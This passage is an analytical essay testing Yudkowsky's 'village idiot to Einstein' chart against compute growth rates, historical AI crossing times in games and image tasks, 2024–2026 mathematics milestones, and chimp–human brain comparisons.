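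| Compute at the rate of chip sales (2.5×) and algorithms (3×) | 0.88 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

The "one to three years" estimate requires algorithmic progress. With training compute alone, crossing a range of two OOMs takes almost three years, and crossing four takes almost six. With threefold algorithmic progress as well, crossing the usual two to four OOMs takes 1.7 to 3.4 years, slightly longer than the estimate at both ends.

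A one-year crossing needs either a narrower range or faster growth than the standard 1.18 OOMs a year. To cross two OOMs in a year, AI would need effective compute to grow a hundredfold. If training compute kept growing fivefold, algorithmic progress would have to be twentyfold. If the range is six OOMs wide, the standard rates give a crossing time of about five years.

### The weakest number

Algorithmic progress is by far the least certain of the three rates. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gave a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, or 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues got a central estimate of sixfold, but their results ranged from no progress to fiftyfold depending on which model families they used.

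Anson Ho, first author on both papers, reviewed the published estimates in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI and found that they ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and guessed tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. If tenfold is right, AI crosses two to four OOMs in 1.2 to 2.4 years, and the short end of "one to three" looks much more reasonable.

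*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, suggests an even higher estimate. It looks at models that reached some level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. Using sixtyfold in the division would shorten a crossing of two OOMs to about ten months.

But this rate is the wrong one to use here, because it measures how quickly others can catch up. One way to catch up is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Ho points out that distillation lets a lab match an existing model with less compute, but not surpass that model with the same compute. AI crosses the human range for the first time at the frontier, where there is no better model to copy.

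At the other extreme, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that, apart from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, the core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The post attributes most of the rest to better data, a few one-off changes, and double counting. For example, a lab buys more chips, which work together less efficiently until its engineers restore the old efficiency. If the repair is counted as algorithmic progress and the new chips as compute growth, part of the gain is counted twice.

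Better data does count as algorithmic progress, though, so 30% is too low for the division. The post's test case suggests a rate in between. A small model called nanochat matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 but cost $73 to train instead of about $43,000, a 600-fold saving in seven years. The post attributes roughly a factor of six to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of 100 for everything else, or 1.9-fold a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, that makes almost exactly one OOM a year. At that rate, crossing the usual band takes two to four years. This is only one case, and the model is small.

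*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studied the cost of running models, not of training them, and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. Its agreement with the first threefold figure is therefore a coincidence, though it is sometimes presented as confirmation.

An estimate of the width can also depend on a growth rate. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* (2026) estimates a width of about two OOMs from single test questions. It first observes that AI scores on a typical benchmark take 6 to 24 months, or about a year on average, to go from 10% to 90%. It then converts that year into one OOM, because effective compute grows by about one OOM a year.

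Dividing the width by the same growth rate undoes the conversion and leaves 90 IQ points at 50 points per benchmark, or 1.8 benchmarks at a year each. The crossing time is therefore 1.8 years whatever the growth rate, even if effective compute actually grows by 1.7 OOMs a year and the range is three OOMs wide instead of two.

This makes the time estimate more robust than the width estimate, but both depend on benchmarks lasting about a year. One reader of the post objected that nobody publishes a benchmark that AI has already mastered, and that designers make benchmarks hard enough that AI won't master them too soon. If that's right, benchmarks typically last about a year partly because of how difficult designers choose to make them.

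### The same widths without the spending boom

If compute had doubled only every two years, as under Moore's law, it would have grown by 0.15 OOM a year. Crossing a range of two OOMs would then take 13 years, a range of three 20 years, and a range of four 27 years. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* makes the same comparison in IQ points. It estimates that AI now gains around 50 points a year, while Moore's law alone would add about 7.

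These long crossings assume that algorithms don't improve at all, which is too pessimistic. If algorithmic progress stayed at threefold a year, total growth would be 0.63 OOM a year, and AI would cross the usual band in three to six years even without the boom. Spending would then matter much less than it first appears to.

However, it's doubtful that algorithmic progress would have stayed so fast. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced, at different scales. In Ho's summary of the experiments, the transformer is 6.3 times as efficient when both use 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Extending the trend to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000.

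The transformer was invented in 2017, but developers gain more from it each time they train a larger model. The usual methods count this growing benefit as continuing algorithmic progress. If the advantage of transformers grew tenfold between 2018 and 2025 only because models got bigger, that would look like progress of about 40% a year, even if nobody had any new ideas.

At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have been worth only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 from a decade of Moore's law. Together they make 0.28 OOM a year, so the crossing takes 7 years for a range of two OOMs, 11 for three and 14 for four. This is probably the fairest estimate of a world without the boom, though it relies on one paper. The paper's experiments didn't measure gains from better data, and they stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so the factor of 20,000 is an extrapolation across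 five orders of magnitude.

AI can take two years or well over a decade to cross the same human range, depending mostly on how much developers spend. A short crossing time by itself is therefore not evidence that the human range is narrow.

In Bostrom's train analogy, the time the train takes to pass Humanville Station depends on the platform's length and the train's speed. Someone who knows only that time can't tell whether the platform is short or the train is fast.

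The width of the range is the crossing time multiplied by the growth rate during the crossing. Suppose AI takes three years to cross. If compute doubled every two years and nothing else improved, the range is less than half an OOM wide, which would be narrow. At 1.18 OOMs a year, it is 3.5 OOMs wide. With Ho's interval for algorithmic progress, it could be anywhere from three to seven OOMs wide. So even an exactly observed three-year crossing would fit both the usual band and the much wider estimates from whole exams.

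Faster algorithmic progress shortens the predicted crossing if the width of the range has been measured independently, but it implies a wider range if the crossing time is what has been observed. An advocate of the chart therefore can't use tenfold progress to get the crossing down to one year and then cite a three-year crossing as proof of a narrow range.

AI progress has already sped up once in the language-model era. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, while models without such reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Any fixed distance on the index therefore takes less than half as long to cross as it would have at the earlier rate, even though the distance between weak and strong human thinkers surely didn't shrink by half in 2024.

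Growth in training compute may soon slow. Part of it came from training runs getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027. They could compensate with more chips, but Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is about 3.3-fold a year, already slower than fivefold. Data may also be a limit, because a tenfold increase in compute requires more than three times as much training data.

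*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a running series of comments on AI hardware, describes how such a slowdown might unfold. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold took one year in 2025–26. Nesov expects the next tenfold increase to take two years, until 2028, and the one after that four years, until 2032, with perhaps a similar amount of qualitative progress each time. If so, AI that entered the human range in 2028 would take far longer to cross it than AI that entered in 2025.

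### If the chart was about elapsed time

An advocate can reply that the chart was always about how long people would have between the first machine as smart as the village idiot and the first as smart as Einstein. If that takes two years, a government has two years to prepare, whether the time is short because the range is narrow or because the labs spent heavily.

For claims about time, that is correct. If AI crosses the human range in a small share of the time it took to get there, anyone who predicted this was right, whatever the cause. But *My Childhood Role Model* puts the two marks close together on the grounds that the two brains have almost the same design. The inference goes from similar brains to a short distance, and from a short distance to a short time. If the distance is long and AI covers it quickly because budgets more than triple every year, the conclusion is true but the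 argument for it fails.

Two imaginary forecasters from 2008 illustrate the difference. The first agrees with Hofstadter that Einstein belongs far to the right, thinks the range is six OOMs wide, and foresees the spending boom. At today's standard rates, this forecaster predicts a crossing of five years. The second accepts Yudkowsky's spacing, thinks the range is only two OOMs wide, expects only Moore's law, and predicts 13 years. If AI then takes four years, the first forecaster's prediction is closer, despite rejecting Yudkowsky's spacing.

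Measuring the crossing as a share of AI's history doesn't solve the problem. The share of time equals the share of distance only if growth is constant, because the growth rate then cancels out. Growth hasn't been constant. If AI crossed a stretch of three OOMs below the village idiot under Moore's law, and a stretch of three OOMs from the village idiot to Einstein at 1.18 OOMs a year, the first would take 20 years and the second 2.5. AI would spend an eighth as long on the second stretch, although a correct chart would show both as the same length.

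A government that cares only about elapsed time can't ignore the cause either, because it may want to know how much time a slowdown would add. Suppose growth falls from 1.18 OOMs a year to 0.28, the rate without the boom. The crossing would then take about five years longer if the human range is two OOMs wide, and 16 years longer if it is six OOMs wide.

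## Crossings on record, from decades in board games to a few years in mathematics

The crossing times given so far are all calculated. But AI has already gone from the bottom of the human range to the top in several skills, so we can compare them with observed times, which range from three years to about fifty.

### Games, photographs and eye scans

Most of the older dates come from AI Impacts (2020), the research project that published Grace's essay on chess. Its researchers looked up when AI first matched a beginner at each of five skills and when it first matched or passed a top human. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, written for the same project, Johnson examined how long AI took to match specialists at spotting a kind of eye damage caused by diabetes.

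| Skill | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | above the highest human rating, 2006 | 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | beats novices, about 1956 | draws with the world champion, 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | better than a beginner, by 1987 | beats the top-ranked player, 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | beats a new player, 1998 | beats a leading professional, 2018 | 20 |
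| Sorting photographs (ImageNet) | untrained person, 2012 | trained person, 2015 | 3 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | just below specialists, 1996 | level with specialists, 2016 | 20 |

Chess has the best data. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts the crossing with the Bernstein program of 1957, the first complete chess program, which played at about 800 Elo. It ends the crossing with Rybka, which reached 2902 in 2006, above 2882, the highest rating any human had achieved by 2020. The "four decades" that writers often quote ends instead in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but winning one match doesn't prove that a program is the stronger player.

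From 1957 to 2006, chess programs gained about 43 Elo points a year, a rough figure because the 1957 rating comes from a chart without sources. Over the next 14 years they gained about 47 a year, reaching a rating of 3558 in July 2020. So they passed the best humans at about the speed they had averaged before. That fits Bostrom's image of a train that doesn't slow down at Humanville Station, although chess programs took half a century to cross the human range.

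The dates for draughts are less certain. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), Arthur Samuel's program appeared on television in 1956 and could easily beat novices, but nobody recorded exactly how well it played. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he was ill. Chinook won the title but never beat Tinsley, so it was close to the top of the human range but perhaps not past it.

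Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that Go programs were better than human beginners by 1987, though they may have reached that level years earlier. The end of the crossing is clearer, because DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. By October, a newer version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100.

Progress in Go was also uneven. In January 2015 Grace described Go programs as "not yet superhuman, but getting close", and AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 28 months later. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* describes AlphaGo as a big leap after a long gradual climb. So a crossing that takes more than thirty years can still end with rapid progress, and anyone extrapolating from the average pace would have expected the last stretch to take much longer.

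In StarCraft, players command armies in real time. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives a crossing of about 21 years, although its start and end dates are 20 years apart. The start date is for the original game and is based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft bots. The end date is for the sequel, StarCraft II, in which DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's championship standings. How good AlphaStar was compared with humans depends partly on whether it is allowed to give commands faster than human fingers can.

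ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is the exception in the table. A person or program gets five guesses at what each photograph shows. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people, including some of the researchers, tried the task without training, and their median score was 81%. The program that won the 2012 contest scored 84.7%. By 2015 the best program scored 95.5%, slightly better than the 94.9% scored by a person who had studied the categories and practiced on a few hundred images.

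The three-year crossing on ImageNet is the shortest in the set, but its endpoints are also the closest together. Nobody trains from childhood to sort photographs into a thousand categories, as chess champions train for chess, so the best score a person could reach is unknown. The lower endpoint is also uncertain. The least accurate of the five untrained people scored 74%, a mark AI passed between the 2010 and 2012 contests. Measured from that person's score, the crossing took three to five years.

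Eye scans are evidence that AI doesn't cross the human range quickly in every image task, even though it did on ImageNet. The first program for diagnosing retinopathy, in 1996, caught 88% of cases, more than the 82% that specialists catch on average. But it correctly cleared only 84% of healthy eyes, compared with 95% for specialists. No program matched specialists on both measures until Google's in late 2016. The two programs are twenty years apart, although Johnson gives the interval as about ten. Those twenty years cover only the last step of the human range.

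### What Grace inferred about general AI

In January 2015, Grace argued that if AI usually crosses the human range slowly in single skills, general AI should also take some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. She cited chess, which had taken about four decades, and backgammon, which had taken about two. Go programs were improving gradually, and machine translation and self-driving cars seemed to be doing the same.

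The argument assumes that general ability is made up of many skills. If each skill improves gradually, and different skills pass through the human range at different times, general performance probably won't improve much faster than the individual skills do. Grace also saw no clear reason why a more general method should improve faster than a narrow one.

She was cautious about this conclusion because chess, Go, poker and backgammon are such similar problems that they "could easily all be exceptions". She also knew of tasks on which AI had crossed the human range in years rather than decades, though most of them were easy or narrow, like arithmetic. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds the quiz show Jeopardy, which is hard to classify. AI went from the level of a weaker champion to beating the best in two or three years, but the distance from an ordinary player to a weaker champion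 is unknown, and AI Impacts guesses that the whole range would have taken at least a decade.

Grace also gave two reasons why general AI might cross the human range faster than AI did in board games. One is that better hardware may have driven most of the progress in chess and Go, while general AI might advance through better algorithms or more training data.

Second, human thinking may benefit more from extra hardware than chess programs do. Grace estimated, using the kind of brain-size calculation that Redwood Research later made, that doubling brain size adds about two SDs of intelligence, or very roughly 300 Elo points. A chess program gained only 30 to 60 points from doubling its hardware. If AI could use hardware as well as the brain seems to, it would cross Grace's 2,000-point human range in about seven doublings instead of 33 to 67. She called each of the correlations behind her brain-size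 estimate "problematic but nevertheless suggestive".

Neither reason involves money, which has probably mattered a great deal. If hardware doubled every two years, it improved by about 7.4 OOMs during the 49 years that AI took to cross the human range in chess. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, 1.18 OOMs a year, the same increase takes a little over six years. This ignores improvements in chess software, which would make the increase larger. Still, it suggests that faster growth accounts for much of the difference between half a century for chess and a few years for language models, and that the human range in general ability needn't be any narrower than the one in chess.

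### Mathematics from 2024 to 2026

To time the crossing for general-purpose models, someone has to decide when AI was at the bottom of the human range. Yudkowsky wrote in 2025 that AI had arguably reached the village-idiot level only with GPT-4o or o1. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and a preview of o1 that September, so by his judgment the crossing began around the middle of that year.

The best record of what happened next is in mathematics, where contests publish their results and proofs can be checked. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world's leading contest for high-school students, experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems in July 2025, just enough for a gold medal. In early 2022, Christiano put the chance of an AI gold by 2025 below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%, according to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

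The date of the gold medal partly reflects luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. With slightly different problems, models of the same ability might have done better or worse. DeepMind's specialized system AlphaProof had also come within one point of gold in 2024, so the best AI system was ahead of the general-purpose models.

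By July 2026, luck no longer mattered much. Systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored a perfect 42 out of 42 under the same official grading as the human contestants. *What AI scores while we can still keep score* estimates that only about one American student gets a perfect score every two years, or one in eight million.

After that, AI began to solve problems that had defeated professional mathematicians. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that govern fluid flow. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis that October. The hypothesis held that any method for solving a basic kind of logic puzzle needs time that grows exponentially with the puzzle's size.

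On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, which a computer can check step by step. The next day, the maintainers of Lean's mathematical library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), after running it through several independent checking programs.

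Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released another set of papers, one of which gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the task of finding the best value of a quantity such as profit under a list of linear constraints. Efficient algorithms already existed, but they needed more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits, and the new one doesn't. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding such an algorithm as one of "the two big open problems in optimization". The other, which OpenAI disproved in the same release, is the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about how many edges one has to follow to get from one corner of a many-sided shape to another.

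The Hirsch conjecture allows a rare comparison with organized human effort. The mathematician Gil Kalai made it the subject of an open online collaboration in 2010, and did the same in 2015 with the sunflower conjecture, a problem about families of sets. Neither collaboration settled its problem. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that the November papers resolved both conjectures.

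The table gives the time from each of Yudkowsky's two starting points, in years.

| Step in mathematics | Date | Since GPT-4o | Since the o1 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the IMO | July 2025 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Full marks at the IMO | July 2026 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | October 2026 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Riemann hypothesis, linear programming | November 2026 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

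At the standard growth rates, crossing a human range two to four orders of magnitude wide should take 1.7 to 3.4 years. AI crossed in about two years if the top of the range is a perfect score at the IMO, and in just over two if it is a proof that generations of mathematicians looked for and failed to find. Both times are within the predicted range.

### Which mathematician, and which idiot?

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both ends of the interval can be disputed. At the top end, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a joint effort. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes press reports that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, so it is hard to tell how far Claude would have gotten alone or with a less expert partner.

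OpenAI's results are better evidence of what AI can do by itself. In October the company released 377 results, most of which its models found from a single prompt. So by autumn 2026 AI had probably passed the best humans at solving problems that someone else has stated. But none of the steps in the table tests the ability to see which questions to ask, on which Einstein's reputation largely rests. Bernhard Riemann also had to think of his hypothesis before anyone could prove it.

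The bottom end is a bigger problem. *What AI scores while we can still keep score* arranges contests as a ladder, calculates how rarely Americans reach each rung, and converts that rarity into a "Math IQ". About one person in 600 reaches the first rung, qualifying for the AIME. This corresponds to a Math IQ of 144, and o1 was the first AI to reach it.

So o1, which Yudkowsky names as a possible village idiot, was already almost at the top of the span from IQ 55 to 145 in contest mathematics. An interval from o1 to the Riemann hypothesis isn't a crossing in either general ability or mathematics, because it starts at the bottom of the range in the first and ends at the top of the range in the second.

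A crossing time for mathematics alone would have to be measured from an earlier date. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimates that AI passed the average person on technical and scientific benchmarks in late 2022. The upper half of the span, from there to o1, took a little under two years. If the lower half took equally long, the full crossing took about three and a half years, at the slow end of the prediction. Getting from the average person to the problems of autumn 2026 took four years, but that distance is longer because those problems are far beyond someone with an IQ of 145.

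AI's Math IQ also rose rather slowly after o1. A perfect score at the IMO corresponds to a Math IQ of 177. AI gained 33 points in the 22 months between o1's preview and the perfect scores, or 18 points a year, and at that rate 90 points would take five years. This may understate the speed, because a contest can't measure anything above a perfect score. The scale is also doubtful near the top, because it is based on how rare a contestant's score is among everyone born in the same year, most of whom never train for a contest. A Math IQ of 177 therefore reflects years of practice as well as talent.

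Even the longest of these estimates, five years, is about a tenth of the time chess took and a quarter of the time StarCraft took. But the ImageNet crossing also took only three to five years, and it happened before anyone built a large language model. A crossing of a few years is therefore fast for AI but has happened before. The difficulty of the skill is new, because few people would put proving theorems on Grace's list of easy and narrow tasks.

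### Slower and unfinished crossings

IQ tests should be a fairer measure of general ability than mathematics contests, and AI has improved more slowly on them. Lott's TrackingAI project began with a public test from Mensa Norway, on which o1 answered 25 of 35 questions correctly. As a precaution, Lott also wrote new questions and kept them offline. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, o1 kept a clear lead over other models on the new questions.

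OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the offline one, as CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports. About one person in 120 scores 136 or more, while about one in seven scores 116 or more. Leaked answers might not explain the whole 20-point gap, because the questions may also differ in difficulty. But anyone who timed the crossing with public tests could get a figure that is much too short.

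The best offline scores have gained 15 to 20 IQ points a year. At that rate, AI would take four and a half to six years to cover the 90 points from 55 to 145. It scored about 125 in the first half of 2026, so it would reach 145 in the second half of 2027. An estimate from single test questions puts the gain at 50 points a year, which would shorten the full crossing to 1.8 years.

Even that assumes a steady pace, but most of the gain came early. Scores rose from about 90 to 116 in the roughly fifteen months before o3 came out in April 2025, then by only about nine points over the following year. The test is too short to prove a slowdown, since one or two lucky answers can move a score by several points. But the scores don't show the acceleration one might expect from the events in mathematics.

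In 2015 Grace expected unevenness much like this, with many skills passing through the human range at different times. She overestimated how long a hard skill would take, at least in mathematics, but she was right that general ability needn't improve as fast as the fastest-improving skill. In 2026 AI passed the best mathematicians at solving stated problems, while its best offline IQ score was about 125, which about one person in twenty reaches.

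Because of this, general ability has no agreed crossing time yet. If the crossing begins only when AI matches a weak human at everything, a single weak skill is enough to keep it from beginning. If it begins with GPT-4o or o1, as Yudkowsky suggests, and ends only when AI matches the best humans at everything, it is still under way. The slow end of the prediction, 3.4 years, would then fall between October 2027 and February 2028. For the prediction to hold for general ability, AI would have to catch up in its weaker skills by then and show that it can find important questions as well as answer them.

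## Whether the human range is narrow beside what lies below it

Claim (b) is that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the gap between the chimp and the village idiot. Claim (c) is that AI crosses the human range quickly compared with the time it took to reach it. Testing either claim requires measuring what lies below the village idiot.

### Chimpanzee brains and human brains

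Brain size is easy to measure in both chimpanzees and humans. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* gives 275 to 500 cubic centimeters for chimpanzees and 1,050 to 1,500 for a sample of 46 men. The middle of the men's range is 3.3 times the middle of the chimpanzees', or about half an order of magnitude larger. If training compute has to grow as the square of a network's size, as it does for language models, the gap in compute is about one order of magnitude.

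The usual estimate for the width of the human range is two to four orders of magnitude. By these figures, the human range is two to four times as wide as the gap between a chimp and an average person, which is one order of magnitude. The village-idiot-to-Einstein chart instead shows the human range as narrower than that gap.

But the one-OOM gap is based on brain size, while the human range of two to four OOMs is based mostly on AI performance. If we use brain size for both, the chart looks right. The largest brain among the 46 men was 1.4 times the size of the smallest. That is a difference of 0.15 OOM, or 0.3 after squaring, which is less than a third of the gap between chimps and humans.

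The two methods give different results because people don't differ mainly in raw computing power. The two to four orders of magnitude are the extra compute developers would need for AI to reproduce a difference that arises in people in some other way. That is the right figure for forecasting how long AI will take to cross the human range, but it doesn't measure the distance between two brain designs, which is what Yudkowsky said his line showed.

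Brain size probably understates the gap between chimps and people too. By Redwood Research's figures, a 12% difference in brain size among people goes with a 0.3 SD difference in IQ. Extending that relationship to a typical chimp's brain, which is 3.3 times smaller than the human average, gives an IQ in the low fifties, about that of the village idiot. Nobody believes chimps are that intelligent, so they must differ from people in something besides brain size.

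Giving chimps and people the same test would be fairer. In one psychology experiment from the 1960s, monkeys, chimpanzees and people learned to pick the odd object out of a set. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best human learners 138. The children needed 550 fewer trials than the chimps, and the best learners needed 622 fewer than the children. The gap among humans is much larger as a ratio, at 5.5 to one, compared with 1.7 to one between chimps and children.

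This is a single old experiment, and a five-year-old is not equivalent to the argument's "village idiot". The task also leaves out language, where chimps fall furthest behind. But the experiment measures both gaps in the same unit, and the gap between humans isn't narrow.

### The human range as a share of AI's history

Claim (c) is about the path AI has taken. Epoch AI's database of AI models goes back to 1950. The largest training run Epoch knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The total distance AI has covered depends on which early system we count from.

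The first entry is Theseus, a robotic mouse that the mathematician Claude Shannon built in 1950. It learned its way through a maze by bumping into walls. *Scaling up* (Our World in Data, 2025) puts the number of walls at 40, so at one operation per wall, Theseus took 40 operations to train. The trend for the early systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) starts at 3 × 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP in 1952. The Perceptron Mark I of 1957, an early neural network, learned to tell whether a card had its mark on the left or the right. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) puts its training at around 700,000 operations.

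The table compares a human range of two to four OOMs with the distance from each of these starting points to Grok 4. It also compares the calculated crossing time of 1.7 to 3.4 years with the time from each starting point to Grok 4's release in 2025.

| Start of the count | OOMs to Grok 4 | Human range as share of OOMs | Crossing as share of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theseus, 1950 | 25.1 | 8 to 16% | 2.3 to 4.5% |
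| Trend line of Sevilla and colleagues, 1952 | 22.2 | 9 to 18% | 2.3 to 4.7% |
| Perceptron Mark I, 1957 | 20.9 | 10 to 19% | 2.5 to 5.0% |

If the human range is six orders of magnitude wide, as whole exams and IQ tests suggest, it covers about a quarter of the distance and takes about 7% of the time.

Errors in the data make little difference. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the least certain records may be off by a factor of 30, or 1.5 OOMs. With errors of that size at both ends, the true size of the 22.2-OOM span could be between 19 and 25 OOMs, and the usual human range would still fill 8 to 21% of it.

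Leaving out algorithmic progress matters more. If algorithmic efficiency has grown threefold a year since 2012, the first year that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied, it adds about six OOMs by 2025, and the human range then fills 7 to 14% of the distance. Methods also improved before 2012, so the true share is probably lower.

In the table, the human range's share of the distance is about four times its share of the time, because AI now advances about four times as fast as its average since 1952. Training compute grew by 0.30 OOM a year from 1952 to 2025, while effective compute now grows by 1.18 OOM a year. On the trend line of Sevilla and colleagues, training compute rose from 3 × 10<sup>4</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP between 1952 and 2010. Those 58 years make up 79% of the time but only 44% of the distance. At its average speed since 1952, AI would take 7 to 13 years to cross the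 human range.

So claim (c) holds if we measure AI's history from the first learning machines, because a crossing of a few years is then a few percent of that history. But the share is small largely because computing grew slowly before 2010.

### GPT-2 as the chimp

A machine that can tell left from right on a card is not on Yudkowsky's chart, which starts with a mouse. Claim (b) starts with a chimp, so testing it against AI's own progress requires deciding which AI system was comparable to a chimp.

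In 2023 a participant in an online forum suggested that GPT-2, released in 2019, was roughly at the level of a chimp, and that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was above the village idiot. By this estimate, AI had taken four years to cover the long gap on the chart, from chimp to village idiot. The short gap from village idiot to Einstein should then take far less time, which implied an AI at Einstein's level within about a year. The participant thought this really unlikely and asked whether Yudkowsky's prediction had failed.

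No such AI appeared within the year. In early 2024 the best models still scored below the average person on Lott's offline IQ test. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026, three years and eight months after GPT-4. If that proof counts as reaching Einstein's level, AI took almost as long to get from the village idiot to Einstein as from the chimp to the village idiot.

Yudkowsky's own dating fits the chart better. He put the village idiot at GPT-4o or o1, and GPT-4o came out a little over five years after GPT-2. The Riemann hypothesis followed two and a half years later, so the second gap took about half as long as the first. Both comparisons somewhat overstate the support for the chart, because the crossing in general ability isn't finished.

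The same labels also allow a comparison in compute. Training compute grew roughly a hundredfold in each of the two steps from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or about four OOMs in total. Four years of threefold annual algorithmic progress add about two more, so the gap between chimp and village idiot is about six OOMs of effective compute. A human range of two to four OOMs would be a third to two-thirds as wide as that gap, and the five to seven OOMs estimated from whole exams would be about as wide. The first result supports a weak version of claim (b) and the second contradicts it, but neither matches a chart that shows the two humans almost touching.

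The labels are open to dispute. Our World in Data notes that by some accounts GPT-2 couldn't reliably count to ten. But it wrote paragraphs of English, which no chimp can do. Several people who answered the question in 2023 thought GPT-4 was far below the village idiot at most of what a village idiot uses a brain for, such as moving through complicated surroundings. The participant replied that this was like judging a dolphin by how well it climbs trees.

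If GPT-4 was not yet a village idiot, the first gap was longer than four years, which fits the chart better. If GPT-2 was already cleverer than a chimp, the first gap was longer still. But choosing labels to save the chart would require dating the village idiot very late. For the second gap to be as short as a tenth of the first, AI that matched a chimp in 2019 would have had to reach the village idiot in about March 2026 and prove the Riemann hypothesis eight months later. Models had already won gold medals in mathematics before March 2026.

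Yudkowsky himself said in 2023 that GPT-4 was staying in a strange, near-human region for longer than he had pictured.

### Why similar brains can differ so much

If the human range is wide, advocates of the chart need to answer a puzzle they raised themselves, which is how people whose brains are nearly identical in design can differ so much in intelligence.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, answers that the cleverest people may have better copies of the same brain design rather than a better design. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slowest has a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic can fix in an afternoon because nearly all the design work is already in the car. A hobbyist's homemade car may be almost as fast as that one and still need two centuries of engineering to match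 the fast ones, so the hobbyist could be wrong to expect it to reach their speeds soon.

Grace's most extreme example is a dead person, whose brain closely resembles a living one. AI surpassed dead humans long ago, but nobody took that as a sign that it would soon surpass living ones. One reader objected that a dead brain differs from a live one in the most important respect, its electrical activity. Grace agreed and said this was her point. Two brains can have similar structures and still differ in what makes one of them work.

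One reason to expect many slightly broken copies is that each generation adds new harmful mutations, while natural selection removes only some of the old ones. The number levels off when selection removes mutations as fast as new ones arise. Suppose that each person is born with one new mutation that slightly harms the brain, and that selection removes 1% of such mutations per generation. The average person then carries 100 of them. If they are scattered at random among people, the standard deviation is 10, so about one person in 740 has fewer than 70 and about as many have more than 130.

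None of these numbers depends on how hard it is to design a better brain. The spread would be the same if a great improvement were one small change away, or if no improvement were possible. Grace concludes that we can't infer how fast AI will improve from the spread of human intelligence, unless the harm from a single mutation is closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly cleverer human.

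This is a strong objection to inferring a short crossing from the similarity of human brains, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be long. AI Impacts draws the same conclusion and suggests what kind of biological finding could help. For example, if people became much smarter when their brains spent more energy on thinking, that would suggest that AI gains a lot from being scaled up.

One of Grace's readers asked whether computers, too, might quickly become better copies of a design they already have. Grace thought this unlikely, because the best AI at any time is the best anyone has designed. It would be strange for a field to put so much effort into a good design and have only broken copies of it.

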